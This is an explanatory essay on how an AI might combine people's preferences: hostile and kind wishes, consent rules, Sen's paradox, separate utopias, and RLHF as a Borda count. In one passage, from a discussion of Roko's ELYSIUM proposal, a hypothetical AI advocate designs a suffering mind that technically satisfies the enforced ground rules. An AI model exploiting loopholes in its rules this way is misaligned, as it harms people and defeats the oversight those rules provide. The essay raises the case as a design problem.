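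Suppose the AI removes hostile preferences, as Harsanyi recommended. Cal's total utility is then just v(Cal), Ben inherits no grudge, and the sum is 2v(Ann) + v(Ben) + 2v(Cal). The AI has to remove the grudge before it calculates Ben's total utility. If it removes the grudge from Cal's utility only afterwards, Ben's still includes some of the hostility, and Ann's weight is 1 instead of 2.

To see what these weights do, suppose the AI can give a cottage to one of the three. It would add 8 units to Ann's personal utility, 10 to Ben's or 6 to Cal's.

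| What the AI adds up | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Cal's weight | Who gets the cottage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilities, if Ben cares about total utilities | 0 | 1 | 2 | Cal |
| Total utilities, if Ben cares about personal utilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | Cal |
| Total utilities without hostile preferences | 2 | 1 | 2 | Ann |
| Personal utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ben |

### Why Ben never comes out ahead

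If Ben cares about personal utilities, his kindness raises the weights of Ann and Cal, much as Primus's raised his siblings'. Neither of them cares about him, so his own weight stays at 1 and his share of the total weight is at most a third. Removing Cal's hostility reduces Ben's share from a quarter to a fifth.

Range normalisation makes Ben's share smaller still. Suppose each person's life can go anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever happens to the other two. Total utility then has a range of 1 for Ann, 3 for Ben and 2 for Cal, so the AI divides Ben's by three and Cal's by two before adding them. The resulting weights are 5/6 for Ann, 1/3 for Ben and 5/6 for Cal, which gives Ben a sixth of the total weight.

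Like Gandhi in his case with Bundy, Ben would choose the last rule in the table because the sum of personal utilities equals his own total utility. He gets the cottage under this rule because he would enjoy it most, and he would give it to Ann without complaint if she would enjoy it more.

This is true only of the Ben who cares about personal utilities. The other Ben, who shares Cal's grudge, wants to maximise v(Ben) + v(Cal), and none of the four sums matches that. The last rule would give him everything he wanted only if he stopped sharing Cal's hatreds.

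Ann, Ben and Cal each favour a different rule. Ann gets her largest share of the weight when the AI counts Ben's kindness and ignores Cal's hostility, and Cal does best when Ben shares his grudge. They can't settle the disagreement by appealing to what they want, and if they bargain, they will need another rule for what happens when talks fail.

### Cederborg's consent rule

Thomas Cederborg's own suggestion, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, keeps the parliament of delegates but changes which preferences count. For each person whose wishes it follows, the AI should ignore any preference about that person unless the preference counts as concern for their well-being or they would approve of the AI taking it into account.

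This removes the threat that the random-dictator baseline gave the fanatics. Their wish to punish heretics isn't concern for the heretics, and the heretics don't approve of it, so the fanatics' delegates have to vote for something else. The heretics therefore no longer need to make concessions to avoid being punished.

If the AI adds up utilities instead of holding a parliament, Cederborg's rule gives Ann, Ben and Cal weights of 2, 1 and 2, the same as Harsanyi's exclusion. The two rules differ in other cases. Everyone else wishes Dave didn't like cracking his knuckles. They needn't be hostile to him, so Harsanyi's exclusion would leave their wish in the sum, while Cederborg's rule takes it out unless Dave agrees. Cederborg's rule can also keep rivalry that a filter on pride would remove, if the person affected consents. For example, Lena enters a baking competition knowing that the other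 bakers want to beat her, and she presumably approves, since a competition in which nobody wanted to win would be no fun.

The rule is weakest where it depends on the word "concern". Lena's mother is sincerely concerned for Lena's well-being when she hopes Lena stays an accountant, so her wish seems to count even if Lena disagrees. An inquisitor who thinks pain will save a heretic's soul could claim the same kind of concern. Cederborg thinks nearly any common-sense reading of the word would remove the threat of the worst punishment. He is probably right about fanatics who think heretics deserve to suffer, but his argument is weaker for people who mean well. The rule could instead require consent for everything, with no exception for concern, but then Lena could also refuse her mother's help.

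That would still do nothing for Ben. Ann will approve of any preference that gives her life more weight, so she will reject Cal's spite but accept Ben's kindness. Lena will likewise accept her ten friends' support when the council rents out its shop. Her popularity will still count against Omar, who has no friends in the town and can't object to her friends' wishes because they are about Lena.

Cederborg applies the rule only to the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If a sadist wants the AI to create new minds and torment them, his wish isn't about anyone in that group, and the new minds can't refuse because they don't exist yet. Cederborg treats giving people some influence of this kind as necessary for a safe design but not sufficient.

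In his view, the rule is at least consistent, because it governs which preferences the AI adopts and doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome. Each person can have the final say over which wishes about herself the AI adopts, whereas the AI could not obey two people who each had the final say over the same pile of stones.

### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) starts from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather they were white. He then proves that giving people even a very small protected sphere of this kind can conflict with the principle that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer.

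His example has two readers and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would be even more pleased if Prude had to. Three principles then apply:

1. Lewd may decide whether he himself reads the book or nobody does, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
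2. Prude has the same freedom, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it.
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, some principle favours another. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

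Adding up utilities gives each option a single number, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. But it breaks one of the principles, and which one depends on what we add up. Suppose that Lewd would gain 3 units of personal utility from reading the book, and Prude would lose 2 from reading it. Lewd would also gain 5 units of total utility from the thought of Prude reading it, and Prude would lose 6 from the thought of Lewd reading it.

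| Who reads the book | Lewd's total utility | Prude's total utility | Sum of total utilities | Sum of personal utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewd | 3 | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Prude | 5 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Maximising the sum of total utilities means Prude has to read a book he hates, which overrides his freedom. Maximising the sum of personal utilities means Lewd gets the book, although both men would rather Prude had it. This second rule, Ben's favourite, can therefore go against what everyone prefers, as it did with the ten friends who wanted to pay for a stranger's operation.

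Counting total utilities doesn't always override people's freedom. If Prude minded Lewd's reading the book by only 2 units, and Lewd gained only 1 unit from Prude's reading it, maximizing the sum of total utilities would also give Lewd the book. In a small group, other people's wishes about your reading may well be weaker than your own, but in a large group they can add up to more. If a million strangers each minded Lewd's reading by 0.00001 units, their objections would total 10 units against his 3.

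The consent rule usually gives the same result here as the sum of personal utilities. Lewd doesn't want Prude's disapproval to count, and Prude doesn't want Lewd's amusement to count, so the AI ignores both and Lewd reads the book. But the exception for concern can bring the paradox back if Prude thinks the book would corrupt Lewd and Lewd thinks it would do Prude good.

The two men could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book on condition that Lewd doesn't. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker version of Sen's freedom that lets people trade it away like this, and it never conflicts with unanimity. An AI could easily arrange such deals by asking each person whether he would approve of the other's wish if the other approved of his. But these deals reward people for doing things that others can't stand. Once Lewd learns what Prude will put up with to stop him from reading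 a book, he has a reason to take an interest in books that Prude finds even worse. The man from the lawsuit had the same incentive when he demanded a whole dollar by threatening to destroy Lena's money.

Other critics, including Robert Nozick and Robert Sugden, thought that Sen had misdescribed freedom. On their view, a right to choose what you read lets you make that choice yourself, and society can then rank the outcomes that are still possible. The right isn't a claim about how society should rank outcomes. This seems a natural way to think about books and bedroom walls. But it means giving up the idea that the AI should maximise one sum over everything, because some choices would no longer be the AI's to make.

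### Separate domains

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes this idea to its extreme, calling for "Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind", each based on one person's extrapolated wishes. An AI advocate acts for each person. A few rules apply everywhere. For example, nobody may use their utopia as a weapon, and nobody may torture an unwilling victim, even if the torturer enjoys it. Advocates may create new minds to live in a utopia, but only minds that would be enthusiastic about existing.

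Ann, Ben and Cal would each get a third of the resources. Cal couldn't reach Ann, so his hostility would have no effect. Ben could give away some of his own third if the rules allowed gifts, but he couldn't move any of Ann's share to Cal, however much more Cal would benefit from it. Ben's kindness would leave him with less, and it wouldn't give anyone extra weight.

Wishes about other people's domains are mostly ignored. Roko accepted that some people have preferences about the whole universe, but thought most care far more about their own surroundings, and that most human conflict comes from living close together. An advocate shouldn't be able to want anything for a stranger. A "cosmic block" would let a person prevent anyone in other utopias from learning about her, apart from the answers to a few set questions, such as whether any torture is going on.

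In the discussion that followed, Cederborg argued that ground rules would not protect Steve from a clever AI that wanted to hurt him. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm but thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate therefore designs OldSteve, a version of what Steve might have become, who believes he has a duty to exist and suffers horribly for reasons within his own mind. OldSteve agrees to his creation and nobody tortures him, so the advocate has broken no rule. Yet Steve would be horrified, since he regards OldSteve as himself. One can add a rule against this trick, but a sufficiently clever advocate will find others. Cederborg's consent rule is instead meant to prevent the creation of an AI that wants to hurt Steve.

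Roko answered that this is a problem only if the advocates are much more capable than the AIs that enforce the rules, and that an advocate who doesn't know of Steve can't design OldSteve. That may be true, but many people in Bob's position already know their own equivalent of Steve. Cederborg took the reply to mean that the AI would have to delete a large part of everyone's memories.

One rule proposed in the discussion is meant for people who can't bear what happens in someone else's utopia. Anyone could block a computation in another domain by giving up as many resources as the computation uses, and both sets of resources would be destroyed. This measures how much people mind, and a sadist would soon run out of resources. But it also favours people who need little. Ten people with modest needs could wipe out the domains of nine people they disliked and live together on the one share they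 had left. Similarly, a 55% majority could give up 45 points of its 55 to destroy everything the other 45% had.

Separation also takes away much of what people want from each other. Lena's bakery needs customers who could have gone elsewhere, and her mother doesn't want a copy of Lena who stayed an accountant. Many people would like to be admired by real people, or to come first in something, and Roko conceded that most would probably fill their utopias with others and put themselves at the top. Those others would have their own wishes, so each domain would face the problem that separation was supposed to solve. Separation works best for conflicts between people who don't want to meet.

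### How developers pool people's preferences now

Companies already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots, though no developer maximises a sum of everyone's extrapolated utilities. They use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual method assumes that all the raters are judging the same underlying quality and that their disagreements are noise.

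Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things, the reward model combines their preferences by ranking answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score, so real systems only approximate the rule.

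The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and have no use for the Pell Grant, a subsidy for poorer students. To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of users rank advice on essays first, campus visits second and the grant last, while the other 20% rank the grant first, essays second and visits last.

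| Topic | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The grant has the highest average value but the lowest Borda count, and its Borda count would still be the lowest if it were worth 2,000 to the students who need it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this kind of training as serving a "mythical" user who represents everybody. It measures the damage by dividing the highest average utility any system could achieve by the average utility people actually get. Here that is 4.8 divided by 2.8, or about 1.7.

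If raters gave each answer a numerical score, a model fitted to those scores in the standard way would learn the average. The developer would then need to normalise the scores, since one rater's 20 may mean the same as another's 3, and raters who wanted more influence could exaggerate.

The Borda count treats hostile and kind wishes alike, because raters report their choices but not their reasons. If Ann, Ben and Cal compare the three possible owners of the cottage in pairs, and we split ties evenly, Ben scores 0.58, Ann 0.50 and Cal 0.42. Ben gets the cottage only because Cal wants anyone but Ann to have it. If Cal were indifferent between the other two, Ann and Ben would swap scores and she would get it. The strength of Cal's hatred makes no difference. This limits a fanatic's influence, but it also means that the mildest dislike would have the same effect.

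Slight changes to the list of answers can also change the winner. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, so the blunt answer wins when these are the only two. Now add a long-winded version of the tactful answer, which everybody thinks is a little worse than the original. The blunt answer still scores 0.55, but the tactful one rises from 0.45 to 0.725 because every rater prefers it to the long-winded version, so it wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular danger for language models, which produce many variants of the same answer, because the outcome may depend on which ones the developer happened to sample.

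Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can exploit the rule too. If the 55% pretend to like the long-winded answer better than the tactful one, the tactful answer's score drops to 0.45 and the blunt one wins again.

Many developers reduce raters' choices on each pair of answers to a single majority verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Adding near-copies of the tactful answer no longer helps it, because most raters prefer the blunt answer to each copy. The Copeland rule is closer to ordinary majority rule, so it risks overriding the 45% who prefer the tactful answer. The Borda count tends to favour answers that hardly anyone objects to, which protects minorities to some extent but can make a chatbot bland.

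Researchers are looking for ways to choose the rule deliberately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that developers can restore both unanimity and majority rule by giving some comparisons more weight in training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that when a single system serves different types of people, a weighted sum of their rewards, plus a constant, is the only combination that always gives the problem a definite answer. Comparisons don't reveal where anyone's scale has its zero, but that doesn't matter in a weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem gives the same form, and neither result determines the weights.

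None of this helps a developer who wants to leave out hostile preferences, because pooled choices don't show who wanted what. If raters split evenly on every pair of answers, they may form two opposed camps, or they may all be guessing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify the types of rater in a pool, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that keeps raters' preferences separate from the start. It represents each rater as her own mixture of a few shared patterns of taste, then applies an explicit voting rule to the results. A developer could use any of the rules for Ann, Ben and Cal at that last step, though the model would still need some evidence of why Cal prefers what he does.

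A different approach is to train a system to settle disagreements. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model argue over 1,100 dilemmas while playing people with opposed priorities, such as cutting costs and raising quality. Training made the model much better at resolving conflicts. But a dialogue that ended without agreement earned a reward of zero, which was also the lowest an agreement could earn, so the model never had a reason to walk away from a bad deal. Refusing is sometimes better, as it would have been for the heretics in Cederborg's parliament, who lost everything by giving way.

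### What developers tell their models about other people

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these treat a user's wishes about other people quite differently than pooled feedback does. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from everyone else affected, whose well-being Claude should still care about. When Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. If a user makes clear that he wants to hurt someone, Claude has a reason to refuse help it would otherwise provide. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user's stated intention to do harm can likewise turn an acceptable request into one the model should decline.

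Such a model should therefore refuse if Cal asks how to ruin Ann's holiday, and help if Ben asks how to pay for it. Ann's interests count whether or not Ben cares about them, and Cal's hostility gets no weight. This is close to adding up personal utilities, although neither document contains a formula. Lena's mother could probably get help with a letter urging Lena to stay an accountant, since the decision would still be Lena's.

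These documents apply to one conversation at a time, and the conversation often makes clear what the user wants. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution is itself the result of combining people's views about which principles to include, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.
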